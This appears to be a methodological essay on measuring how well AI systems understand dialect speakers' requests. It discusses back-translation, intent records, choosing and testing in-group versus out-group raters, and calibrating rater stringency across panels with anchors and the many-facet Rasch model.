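A common check is back-translation, which means translating the standard version back into the dialect and comparing the result with the original. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 AAVE tweets into standard English and back, and an automatic measure put the average similarity between the originals and the back-translations at 0.95 out of 1. Three native speakers also reviewed 2,000 examples. In 91.3% of cases, all three gave the same verdict on whether the meanings were equivalent, but that figure measures their agreement, not the share of translations that were correct.

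Back-translation can miss errors when the same translator works in both directions. A translator who thinks "just now" means "right now" may translate the first phrase as the second and then back again. The result matches the original even though the standard version is wrong.

Automatic similarity scores have a related weakness. Yang used one to check the tweets from Groenwold and colleagues. The AAVE and standard versions averaged 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts, but standard tweets with some letters swapped at random scored 0.956. The score can rule out a translation about a different subject, but it could easily miss a lost sad face or a wrong time.

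A more reliable check uses different people for each step:

1. A speaker of the dialect who has not seen the original translates the standard version back.
2. Another speaker compares the back-translation with the original and notes any difference in what the writer wants, including tone and timing.
3. Three further speakers read the original beside the standard version and answer separately whether one reply could satisfy both writers, and whether each version sounds like something a person would type.
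4. The original author settles any disagreement. If the author is unavailable, the evaluator drops the pair.

The evaluator should publish how many pairs failed, and calculate the gap both with and without the pairs that reviewers disputed. If the gap shrinks sharply without them, much of it may have come from the translations. But the most distinctive dialect usages are the hardest to translate, so a set that keeps only the easy pairs will understate the difficulty that speakers face.

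### An intent record

The evaluator can give every grader a short record of what the requester meant. The record below is for the invented request sent from Johannesburg at 2 pm. The requester wrote down her goal before she saw a reply, and then answered two follow-up questions about timing.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Remind me to phone my sister just now" |
| Goal, in the user's words | "I want to ring her in a little while, once I've finished lunch." |
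| Follow-up answers | Any time from 2:15 to 3:30 would do. After that, her sister is at work. |
| Acceptable readings | A reminder for later this afternoon, at a time the assistant chooses or asks about |
| Unacceptable readings | A reminder straight away; a phone call placed now; a remark that she has just phoned her sister |
| What a response must do | Show that it took the request as one for a reminder, a little later, to phone her sister |
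| What does not count | Tone, spelling, the variety of English in the reply, or whether the app can set reminders |

With this record, a grader who has never heard the South African usage can mark a reminder set for 2:30 as a pass. "I can't set reminders, but try her in half an hour" also passes, because the model understood the request even though it could not carry it out. "Calling your sister now" fails, even though it sounds helpful.

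The record also settles how to score clarifying questions. "Would half past two suit you?" passes because even another South African could not know the exact time she had in mind. "Do you mean right now or later?" fails because "just now" means "later" in South African English.

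## Choosing human raters from inside or outside the group

When there is no record of what a requester meant, evaluators often rely on raters from the requester's own group. The evidence only partly supports this practice. Some outsiders badly misread a dialect without noticing, but others understand it about as well as its native speakers do, and insiders also misjudge what a writer meant.

### What outsiders misread

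In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested how accurately certified court reporters in Philadelphia transcribed African American English (AAE). Certification requires 95% or 98% accuracy, depending on the organisation, but does not test nonstandard dialects. Our Weekly (2019) reported that the court reporters got 82.9% of the words right on everyday AAE sentences. One test sentence was "That cop partner been got transferred," in which stress on "been" means that the transfer happened a good while ago. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), one reporter wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred."

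According to Language Magazine, the reporters transcribed 59.5% of the sentences accurately, but 77% of the time they could not paraphrase what they had heard. If both figures cover the same sentences, the reporters transcribed at least 36% of them correctly without being able to say what they meant. A rater who can repeat a request word for word may likewise not know what it means.

The rates may not apply to grading, because graders can reread written requests, although writing also leaves out the stress on "been". About 26% of the reporters were Black, so not all of them were outsiders by race. The study shows that trained professionals can misunderstand AAE, but its figures don't measure how much better fluent speakers would do.

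Abu Farha and Magdy (2022), in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, compared insiders and outsiders directly. Twenty-two native Arabic speakers labelled 1,400 Arabic sentences whose writers had stated the dialect and whether they meant the sentence sarcastically. Each sentence received five labels. The next table gives the raters' F1 scores for sarcasm. F1 combines the share of sarcastic sentences that raters caught with the share of their sarcasm labels that were right. A perfect rater scores 1. Maghrebi is the Arabic of North Africa west of Egypt.

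| Dialect of the text | Egyptian raters | Levantine raters | Gulf rater | Maghrebi raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Levantine | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Gulf | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Maghrebi | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Abu Farha and Magdy recommend recruiting native speakers of each dialect, but their scores support a narrower recommendation. Native speakers were not clearly the best raters for any dialect, and the Levantine raters did about as well as native speakers or better on all four. But the Egyptian and Maghrebi raters did much worse than the others on Gulf texts. Excluding non-native speakers would have removed the Levantine raters, who were the best overall, from the other three dialects. However, the numbers are small. Only one rater spoke Gulf Arabic, and only ten of the Gulf texts were sarcastic.

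The raters also had to name the dialect of each text. Egyptian raters mistook more than half of the texts in each of the other dialects, and more than half of those in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, for Egyptian. People who think they are reading their own dialect have no reason to suspect they have missed something. Half of the raters were Egyptian, so this confusion could affect a large share of the labels on a crowd platform that accepts any Arabic speaker.

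### How much shared background helps

Li and colleagues tested whether people read a writer's emotions better when they share the writer's background. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted 729 of their own posts and labelled the emotions each one expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three were in-group raters, who matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three were out-group raters, who differed on at least two of these. Five LLMs also labelled every post: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues compared the majority vote within each set of raters with the writer's own labels. In the table below, precision is the share of the raters' labels that the writer had also chosen, and recall is the share of the writer's labels that the raters found.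 All figures are averages over the emotions.

| Raters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in-group raters | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Three out-group raters | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Raters who shared the writer's background did slightly better than those who did not. The difference was statistically significant, but it shrank to 0.30 against 0.28 when Li and colleagues scored each rater separately instead of taking majority votes. Raters were matched to writers on demographics, and two people of the same age, gender and race may have learned different dialects, so the result is weaker evidence about raters chosen for fluency in the writer's dialect.

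Sharing an author's background also did not let raters know what the author felt. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. A reader of any background could miss the optimism. Many of the posts that raters labelled least accurately came from Reddit discussions and appeared without the surrounding conversation, so in-group raters had no more of that context than other raters.

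Scores of about a third understate how well raters understood the posts. There were 28 labels to choose from, and a rater who picked "joy" when the author picked "excitement" got no credit. Even a perfect reader would have scored below 1, because some authors chose "neutral" for posts with plainly emotional wording, and the researchers kept labels that looked doubtful since nobody could check them.

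The LLMs outscored people only because they had higher recall, finding more of the authors' emotions with about the same precision. In-group raters matched or beat them on grief, sadness and curiosity. Telling the LLMs the author's age, gender and race raised their scores only marginally. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the study did not select posts for dialect, so the results do not show that LLMs can read a group's dialect better than the group's own members.

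A small pilot shows how easily an apparent effect of shared traits can arise by chance. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations between chatbots and 11 people, who recorded how they felt and which replies they preferred. Three raters then tried to predict those records for seven of the conversations. With the first two raters, accuracy seemed to depend strongly on sharing the participant's gender (a correlation of 0.78). The third rater was a man who predicted the preferences of mostly female participants well, and adding him reduced the correlation to 0.40, which was not significant. Shared education level was barely significant at 0.54, but the researchers tested many traits, and one could easily reach significance by chance. The pilot is far too small to rule out a modest effect like the one Li and colleagues found.

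The individual raters differed much more. When predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, one was right 50% of the time (no better than guessing), one 63% and one 72%. The rater who scored 63% had also been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, he predicted his own recorded preferences in only 60% of the pairs and did not reproduce his original rating of how well the chatbot's replies had suited him, so even sharing every trait with the participant did not make him a reliable judge of what the participant had wanted.

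### Panels without the writers' own labels

Many studies use in-group raters because they cannot ask the writers. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested whether emotion-detection programs find too much anger in AAVE. The study used 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many AAVE features. Twelve people labelled the tweets, but for those with many AAVE features, the researchers used only the labels from the three raters who were African American speakers of AAVE. SpanEmo, a widely used emotion detector, found anger in 60% of the AAVE-dense tweets labelled as not angry, compared with 25% of the other tweets labelled as not angry.

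A program's false alarm rate depends on whose labels define a tweet without anger. Suppose in-group raters see no anger in 100 tweets and the program labels 60 of them angry, a false alarm rate of 60%. Now suppose out-group raters see anger in 30 of those 60 tweets and in none of the other 40. By their labels, only 70 tweets are free of anger, and the program is wrong about 30 of them, or 43%. The program's output is the same, but its false alarm rate is lower because the out-group raters share some of its mistakes.

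Something like this probably happened with the real tweets, although Dorn and colleagues don't give the false alarm rate by out-group labels. They report that the better programs agreed more with out-group than with in-group raters on joy, anger and disgust. The out-group raters' and programs' labels also correlated more strongly with swear words and slurs than the in-group raters' labels did.

The in-group raters marked anger more often than the out-group raters did, so the 60% probably doesn't just reflect three people who are slow to call a tweet angry. The in-group raters also agreed with one another fairly well about anger. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when raters always agree, was 0.71 among them and 0.50 among the out-group raters.

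Three raters are still a weak basis for a claim about AAVE. Two of them labelled 76% of the AAVE-dense tweets and a single rater labelled the other 24%, so the standard for about 100 tweets is one person's reading. Tweets outside the AAVE-dense set had 3.4 raters on average. The number of raters affects how often an emotion counts as present, so part of the contrast between 25% and 60% may come from how the researchers built the labels. Four of the 12 raters also co-wrote the study, and two of the co-authors are Black AAVE speakers, so some in-group labels may come from people who knew what the study was testing. Dorn and colleagues call the labels "silver" rather than "gold" because a small sample cannot represent a whole community. Their result is good evidence that the programs detect anger where a few fluent readers do not. Establishing the size of the error would require more raters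 or labels from the tweets' writers.

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues show what local knowledge can add. They studied 1,851 tweets with images, posted by people connected to a young gang member in Chicago. Two African American residents recommended by a local violence prevention organisation labelled the tweets for aggression, loss and substance use. Two social work students did the same after about two weeks of training. The residents marked aggression in 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets, and the students in 2.9% and 4.8%.

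Interviews with the residents explained some of the difference. They could tell "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows membership, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. They also recognised that a handmade card had been sent from prison and that drawn faces were of local rappers who had been killed. The students sometimes misread "asl", which meant "as hell" in these tweets. Patton and colleagues point out that adding more student raters would probably not have revealed what the hand signs meant, because neither student connected the signs with aggression.

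One of the students was African American, so race alone did not supply this knowledge. But knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Patton and colleagues suggest that the residents may have marked aggression on weaker evidence because missing a threat could lead to the death of someone they know, and that the students may have been reluctant to reinforce a stereotype. If so, the two pairs differed in how much evidence they required to mark aggression. The residents were not more lenient on every label, since they were less likely than the students to mark substance use when an image showed a joint. Without labels from the people who posted the tweets, nobody can say which pair was more accurate.

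The same problem affects a larger study of harmful chatbot replies. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had people try to provoke a chatbot into hate speech or stereotypes about particular groups, and had raters judge whether it had broken the rules. In-group raters said it probably or definitely had in 45% of cases. For out-group raters, the text of the paper gives 30% but the table gives 39%. The table also gives out-group rates of 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, so the combined rate should be about 41%. The 30% is therefore probably a misprint, and the real difference is more likely 4 to 6 points than 15. Of the two categories, only hate speech showed a significant difference, with 50% for in-group raters and 41% for out-group raters.

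In-group raters flagged more replies, but their flags were not necessarily more accurate. They more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes, which outsiders may have missed or considered acceptable. The two groups also rated mostly different dialogues, since only 17% had raters of both kinds. There is a good argument for giving members' judgement of harm more weight, because they are the people the reply demeans. That argument doesn't apply to judging whether the model understood the writer, because another member of the group can be wrong about what the writer meant.

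### Testing comprehension instead of matching demographics

An evaluator who wants to measure understanding should therefore choose raters by how well they read the group's requests. Demographic categories are a poor substitute, and so is asking people what they know. Abu Farha and Magdy asked raters which dialects they were familiar with. Maghrebi speakers who said they did not know Levantine Arabic scored 0.41 on Levantine texts, while those who said they did scored 0.29. Part of that difference may be due to chance, because the second figure is based on only 30 labels. Their entry test used sentences that were clearly sarcastic or clearly not, so it could catch people who answered at random but didn't measure knowledge of particular dialects.

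A better test uses requests whose writers have recorded what they wanted:

1. The evaluator picks about 20 requests from the group. Half contain a usage that outsiders often misread, such as the South African "just now". The other half are plain, to catch candidates who find hidden meanings everywhere.
2. Each candidate writes down what the requester wants before seeing any reply. Multiple-choice answers would be quicker to mark, but they give the correct reading away.
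3. Someone who doesn't know the candidate's background compares the answers with the writers' own records.
4. Candidates who pass then grade replies to other requests with known meanings, including replies that sound helpful but misunderstand the request. This shows whether they can apply the scoring rules as well as read the dialect.

A 20-request test separates good raters from poor ones only roughly. With a pass mark of 16, a candidate who reads 60% of requests correctly has a 5% chance of passing, but one who reads 80% correctly has only a 63% chance. Lowering the mark to 14 raises those chances to 25% and 91%. Where suitable raters are scarce, using the lower mark and giving borderline candidates a second test rejects fewer suitable people.

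Evaluators should hold every group's raters to the same standard. If an evaluator tests the AAE panel but lets anyone grade the Standard American requests, the panels may make errors at different rates. Raters from the majority group can also misread their own group's requests, especially when the requester is of a different age or from a different region.

Some outsiders will pass a comprehension test, and there is no reason to exclude them. But the test covers only usages the evaluator already knows about, so a panel also needs community members who can point out others. The Chicago residents, for example, explained the hand signs to the researchers. Recruiting within the community first and then testing everyone brings in these members while still checking that each rater understands the known usages. If insiders and outsiders who passed the test have the same sensitivity and specificity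 on a shared sample, the evaluator can use either group for the remaining replies.

### How many raters

Having more raters score each reply corrects individual slips. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But errors are not independent when raters share a misreading, and on the requests that most outsiders misread, a larger panel of outsiders is more likely to be wrong. If only 20% of possible raters know that "just now" can mean "later", a majority of three will correctly read a request that uses it that way about 10% of the time, and a majority of five about 6%.

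The number of raters on the panel also matters. Suppose the share of replies that individual raters pass varies within their group with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of three such raters has a standard error of about 6 points, however many replies they grade. With 12 raters, it falls to about 3. With a panel of three, the choice of raters alone could therefore easily create or hide a 10-point gap.

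A sensible starting point is to have three raters score each reply, drawn at random from a panel of at least a dozen for each group. Every pair of raters should score some of the same replies so that the evaluator can compare them. Fewer raters are enough when graders have an intent record. If an evaluator can find only three fluent speakers, it is better for them to write and check those records than to serve as the whole grading panel. The published result should then state how many people were involved.

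### Letting raters abstain

Raters who don't understand a request should be able to say so. Otherwise they have to guess, as Abu Farha and Magdy suspect some of their raters did. Li and colleagues gave people and LLMs an "unrecognizable" option for posts they could not confidently label. For grading, two options help: "I don't know what this person is asking for" and "I know what they want, but I can't tell whether the reply understood it". Choosing the first shows that the rater lacks knowledge, while choosing the second may show that the reply is vague.

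Dropping those replies makes a group's results look better if raters abstain mostly on hard requests. Suppose a model understood 80 of 100 requests, and raters abstain on 20, 10 of which it understood. It understood 70 of the remaining 80, so the measured rate rises from 80% to 87.5%. If raters abstain more on one group's requests than on another's, the measured gap between the groups changes too.

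When a rater abstains, the reply should instead go to another rater who passed the test, and then to the requester if possible. If nobody can settle some replies, the evaluator can calculate the rate twice, counting those replies first as failures and then as successes. In the example, that gives a range of 70% to 90%, which is wide but includes the true rate. Publishing how often each group's raters abstained also shows readers where the panel lacked the knowledge to judge.

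Letting raters abstain does not catch misreadings they don't notice, such as when Egyptian raters took Gulf texts for Egyptian. Asking raters to name the dialect, or to restate the request in a few words, can reveal some of these. In the Arabic study, raters generally detected sarcasm better when they had identified the dialect correctly. For Levantine raters reading Egyptian texts, F1 was 0.70 when they had the dialect right and 0.46 when they didn't. But Egyptian raters did worse on the Gulf texts they had correctly recognised as Gulf. When a rater names the wrong dialect, it is therefore better to get a second opinion than to discard the verdict.

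### Differences within a group

A group's name can cover several varieties of a language. Levantine raters recognised only 29% of the Levantine texts as their own dialect and mistook 40% for Gulf Arabic. Abu Farha and Magdy suggest this is because southern Levantine is closer to Gulf Arabic than northern Levantine is. Dorn and colleagues used only tweets from Los Angeles because AAVE varies by region, and added features from local speech, such as "steady" for something that happens continuously and intensely. Age can matter too, as it did among the British women in Oprea and Magdy's sarcasm study.

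Evaluators can't match raters to writers on everything. Li and colleagues used three age groups, two genders and three races, which made 18 combinations with an average of about seven authors each, too few to tell which trait mattered. It is more practical to record where each writer and rater learned the dialect and their approximate age, and to spread each writer's requests over raters who differ on these. If verdicts depend on a rater's region, the evaluator can assign requests by region. If the panel lacks an important part of the group, the published claim should leave that part out, so a panel from Los Angeles would support a finding only about AAVE in Los Angeles.

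Fluent raters from the same town may still disagree about a request, sometimes because its wording is ambiguous. An evaluator should therefore not remove raters merely because they are often in the minority.

### The burden on small communities

In-group raters are often hard to find. Li and colleagues wanted to include Hispanic and non-binary people, but their recruitment platform had too few. They also struggled to find Asian participants aged 44 to 59. Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they had planned. If these difficulties arise on large American platforms, an evaluator who needs speakers of a less common language may have to depend on a handful of people.

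Having community members grade every reply takes a lot of their time. Suppose an evaluator tests five models on 500 requests, with three raters for each reply and a minute for each verdict. The 7,500 verdicts take 125 hours, and every new model adds another 25 hours. If members instead spend three minutes checking an intent record for each request, they need 25 hours in total, and trained outsiders can use the records to grade new models. Members should still grade a random sample of each new model's replies, because a model may misunderstand a request in a way the record doesn't cover.

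Evaluators can also send members only the cases where their knowledge is likely to matter. Patton and colleagues trained a simple program to predict when the Chicago residents and the students would disagree. After only 50 tweets, its F1 score was about 0.55, compared with about 0.25 for a baseline that used only the overall rate of disagreement. The program used image features, and a text-only version did much worse, so the method may work less well for typed requests. It can learn only from disagreements that have already occurred, so evaluators should also send members a random sample of replies that look uncontroversial.

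Using raters from a small community can also compromise privacy. The Chicago residents recognised people in the photographs, and a speaker of a small dialect may recognise the author of a request from a turn of phrase or a family story. Recognising the author can help the rater interpret the request more accurately, but the requester may not want a neighbour to know what they asked a chatbot. Requesters should know before they take part that people from their community may read their messages, and should be able to withdraw any message. Raters should be able to decline to rate a request if they think they know who wrote it.

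Recruiting through a local organisation, as Patton and colleagues did, can reach people who don't use survey platforms. But the recruits may know each other and share the organisation's outlook, so it is better to work with several organisations. Weidinger and colleagues paid raters for their time, so that nobody gained by rushing, and paid at least the local living wage. They also built in breaks and let raters skip distressing material. Such terms make raters more likely to return to grade the next model, which helps when a panel is hard to replace.

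## Putting raters from different groups on one scale

Recruiting a separate panel from each group may help raters understand the requests, but it makes the groups' results harder to compare. Even raters who understand a request equally well can differ in stringency, which is how readily they mark a response down. Suppose an assistant sets the Johannesburg user's reminder for the right time but labels it "Family call". One rater passes the reply because the user will know what the label means. Another fails it because the label doesn't mention the user's sister. If one group's panel has stricter raters, that group's pass rate falls. An evaluator who sees only the pass rates cannot tell whether the raters were stricter or the model understood the group less well.

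### The Egyptian and Iraqi benchmark

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*. Native speakers wrote 103 questions about culture or language, 70 in Egyptian Arabic and 33 in Iraqi Arabic. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Meta's Muse Spark gave 302 responses, and one native speaker of the relevant dialect graded each response. The questions test knowledge more than understanding of a request, but the difficulty of comparing two panels is the same.

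Each question's writer listed what a correct answer must contain and assigned points to each item before any of the tested models answered. After reading a response, the grader added a deduction for each error they noticed, so a score could be negative. One question asked what Iraqis call their 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes, which they name after the notes' red and green colours. Muse Spark scored −70% because it earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26 for errors such as attributing the names to inflation after 2003.

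All three models scored higher on the Egyptian questions than on the Iraqi ones, for both culture and language. On culture, Gemini averaged 67% for Egyptian and 17% for Iraqi, Muse Spark 64% and −23%, and Grok 19% and −9%. Abdoli and colleagues did not attribute the gaps to the models alone, because a later analysis led them to conclude that the Egyptian graders were more lenient. The Egyptian graders wrote fewer deductions per response and passed answers more readily.

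Abdoli and colleagues' main argument compares types of error. A lenient grader might accept cultural misattribution, such as giving a real Iraqi nickname to the wrong banknote, or ambiguous framing, such as phrasing that no native speaker would use. But the researchers assumed that a hallucination, such as an invented term, is wrong however strict the grader is. The Egyptian counts in the table below are derived from the published ratios.

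| Type of error | Errors in 99 Iraqi responses | Errors in 203 Egyptian responses | Iraqi rate ÷ Egyptian rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural misattribution | 172 | about 3 | 117 |
| Ambiguous framing | 172 | about 9 | 39 |
| Hallucination | 140 | about 170 | 1.7 |

Abdoli and colleagues reasoned that if the models simply knew Iraqi Arabic less well, hallucinations should show a similarly large difference. They don't, so much of the difference in the other two types may come from the graders.

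### Is hallucination immune to stringency?

Raters agree well about hallucinations when they have a verified answer to check against. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared responses with verified answers and supporting evidence, and their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for all 17 models. But when annotators for *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) marked the hallucinated parts of responses, their kappa on whether a response contained any hallucination was only 0.39 to 0.55, even after a pilot round and a revision of the guidelines.

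The Arabic graders had a reference answer to each question, but it didn't cover everything a response might add. For example, Muse Spark added a nickname for the 50,000 dinar note that was invented and that nobody had asked for. A grader had to recognize the mistake and then decide whether to deduct points for an irrelevant error. A grader's strictness can affect that decision even when the facts are clear.

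The error types also overlap. The grader recorded the nickname for the 50,000 dinar note as a hallucination, but a wrong nickname for the 25,000 dinar note as a misattribution, because Iraqis use that word for 250 dinars. Abdoli and colleagues give attributing a custom to the wrong region as an example of hallucination. If Egyptian graders filed such errors under hallucination, that alone could produce a very large ratio for misattribution and a small one for hallucination. It would not explain the whole difference, because the Iraqi rate is still about 5.5 times the Egyptian rate when all three types are combined.

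The largest ratio is also unstable, since one more misattribution in the Egyptian responses would lower it from 117 to 88 and one fewer would raise it to 176. The hallucination ratio depends heavily on Grok, which produced 106 of the roughly 170 Egyptian hallucinations. On Iraqi questions, Grok more often failed to give the term at all, which left it less opportunity to invent an answer.

Models could also have different weaknesses in the two dialects. A model trained on much more Egyptian Arabic may use Egyptian words in Iraqi answers but rarely do the reverse. That would be a real failing of the model, and it would raise misattribution far more than hallucination. Abdoli and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the graders, though they were right not to blame the models for all of it. The evidence of leniency is also ambiguous, since fewer deductions could mean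 better responses.

The LLM judges in the study cannot settle the question either. They worked from the list of errors that the human grader had recorded, so any errors that the Egyptian graders let pass were missing from the judges' lists too. GPT-5.4 scored responses 1.1 points below the human graders on average, while Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen Plus scored them 2.0, 3.3, 6.1 and 6.6 points above. Abdoli and colleagues therefore call these four judges lenient. But the judges could overlook an error on the list and could not add one, so every disagreement about a deduction made a judge look lenient.

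### Giving the panels something in common

The simplest remedy is to have both panels grade some of the same responses, known as anchor items. If one panel consistently scores these lower, the difference comes from how the panels grade rather than from the responses.

Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* to compare translation quality across 14 languages. Each language had its own raters, but all of them knew English, so they also graded the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each made up of a machine translation and a human reference translation. If raters averaged 3.2 on pairs with an agreed average of 3.0, the researchers subtracted 0.2 from their other scores. Before adjustment, translations into English averaged 4.94 out of 5 from Hindi and 4.61 from Portuguese. After adjustment, they averaged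 4.64 and 4.65.

No independent measure could confirm the adjusted scores, but they fit the researchers' expectation that Portuguese would be easier to translate. The adjustment also raised the scores' correlation with an automatic quality score from 0.80 to 0.85. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people apply the same standard when comparing two English sentences as when comparing a Hindi sentence with an English one.

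For Egyptian and Iraqi panels, anchors could be replies to requests in Modern Standard Arabic. Each request should come with an intent record, so that a difference in scores is unlikely to come from one panel misreading the request. The replies should range from clear successes to clear failures and include many doubtful cases, because raters with different standards will still agree on the obvious ones.

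Cross-graders, people fluent in both varieties, can also link the panels. For example, an Iraqi who has lived in Cairo for years could grade responses from both sets, including some that each panel has already graded. V-Dem, which measures democracy around the world, relies partly on this method. Its experts mostly rate countries they know well, and two experts may choose "somewhat" and "not really" for the same conditions. About 600 of them, or 12%, have also rated at least one other country over the same years. Cross-graders should pass the comprehension test in both varieties, since someone who reads Egyptian better than Iraqi may make the panels' standards look different even if they are the same.

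Evaluators who can't find such people can use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases that everyone rates. King, Murray and colleagues proposed them in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004) for surveys in which people rate themselves. Because the case is the same for everyone, differences in the ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale. For grading, a vignette could describe both the request and the response in neutral terms: "A user wanted a reminder for later in the afternoon. The assistant set it for straight away, then offered to change the time." Raters don't need to know a dialect to decide whether that response shows understanding.

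Vignettes work only if raters judge invented cases by the same standard as real ones, and if every group understands the vignette the same way. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested both assumptions, using World Health Organization surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries. The results were encouraging for the first, but people in different countries and social classes seemed to interpret the same vignette as describing different levels of health. A vignette that describes observable actions, such as the time an assistant chose, leaves less room for different interpretations than one that calls a reply "mostly helpful".

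### The many-facet Rasch model

When many raters grade overlapping sets of responses, the many-facet Rasch model can estimate everyone's stringency at once. Examination boards use it to make scores from different examiners comparable. Applied to chatbot responses, the formula is:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = Qₙ − Dᵢ − Sⱼ − Tₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that rater j gives response n a score of k on criterion i, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score.
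- Qₙ is the quality of response n, meaning how well it shows understanding.
- Dᵢ is the difficulty of criterion i, which is higher if responses seldom meet it.
- Sⱼ is the stringency of rater j, which textbooks call severity.
- Tₖ is the threshold for a score of k, or how hard it is to get k instead of k − 1.

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of the higher score, measured in logits. For pass-or-fail verdicts on a single criterion, D and T can be set to zero, so the log-odds of a pass are Q − S. The same difference in stringency changes the chance of a pass more when the outcome is less certain. If a rater of average stringency (S = 0) has an 80% chance of passing a response, a rater one logit stricter has a 60% chance. If the average rater's chance is 95%, the stricter rater's is 87%.

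In a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes fitted the model to the scores 18 trained raters gave to German essays. The strictest and most lenient raters were 4.64 logits apart, about a third of the range between the best and worst writers. Eckes concludes that training makes individual raters more consistent but rarely makes them similar enough in strictness. The model can instead estimate the score each essay would have received from an average rater.

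This works only if shared responses or shared raters link the whole dataset. Suppose panel A grades only group A's responses, panel B grades only group B's, and all responses within a group have the same quality. Panel A has a stringency of 0 and group A's responses have a quality of 2, so panel A passes 88% of them. Panel B passes 73% of group B's. The table gives three explanations of panel B's rate. For each one, the last column shows how often panel B would pass anchor items with a quality of 1, which panel A passes 73% of the time.

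| Explanation | Quality of B's responses | Stringency of panel B | B's pass rate | Panel B's pass rate on anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model understands B less well | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| The model understands both equally well, but panel B is stricter | 2 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| The model understands B better, but panel B is much stricter | 3 | 2 | 73% | 27% |

Without anchors, the three explanations predict identical verdicts, so more responses or more raters on each panel would not help to choose between them.

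Software may still give an answer if the user adds an assumption. It will attribute the whole gap to the model if the user assumes that both panels are equally strict on average, or set the gap to zero if the user assumes that both groups' responses are equally good. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that such constraints are partly arbitrary and recommends analysing scores while raters are still working, so that missing links can be added.

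A few links can be enough to connect the data. In the German exam, one rater graded two essays from each of the other 17 raters' sets. Without that rater, the others would have split into three groups that nobody could compare with each other, so every comparison between those groups depends on one person's consistency. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends having every rater grade the same linking set of responses if most responses can have only one rating.

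### Adjusting a measured gap

Suppose raters score understanding from 1 to 5. Panel A gives group A's responses an average of 4.4, and panel B gives group B's an average of 3.8, a gap of 0.6. Both panels also grade 100 anchors, which average 3.5 from panel A and 3.1 from panel B. Panel B is 0.4 stricter, so the evaluator adds 0.4 to group B's average:

adjusted gap = 4.4 − (3.8 + 0.4) = 0.2

Two-thirds of the measured gap came from the difference in stringency between the panels. The adjustment also adds uncertainty, because 100 anchors give only an estimate of that difference. Suppose each group has 400 responses, scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between the panels varies from anchor to anchor with a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval is then 0.46 to 0.74 for the unadjusted gap and −0.01 to 0.41 for the adjusted gap. The adjusted interval includes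 zero, so the evaluator can no longer be confident that there is a gap.

Each rater should grade the same share of the anchors as of the other responses. Otherwise the adjustment may correct for the stringency of someone who did little of the grading. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that stringency can drift over time. Mixing the anchors in throughout the work is therefore better than grading them all on the first day.

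### When stringency depends on the type of error

Adding 0.4 to every score assumes that panel B is stricter than panel A by the same amount on every response. Suppose panel B takes off one more point than panel A when a response uses words from the wrong dialect, but otherwise applies the same standard. If 40% of the anchors contain this error, panel B will average 0.4 lower on them. But the right correction for group B's scores depends on what share of group B's own responses contain the error.

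| Group B's responses with wrong-dialect words | Correction needed | Gap by panel A's standard | Gap after adding 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The adjusted gap is correct only in the middle row. In the first row, the adjustment hides most of a real gap, and in the last row, it puts the wrong group ahead. If the anchors were all in a standard language, with no wrong-dialect words, the panels would agree on them perfectly and the evaluator would leave the gap at 0.6.

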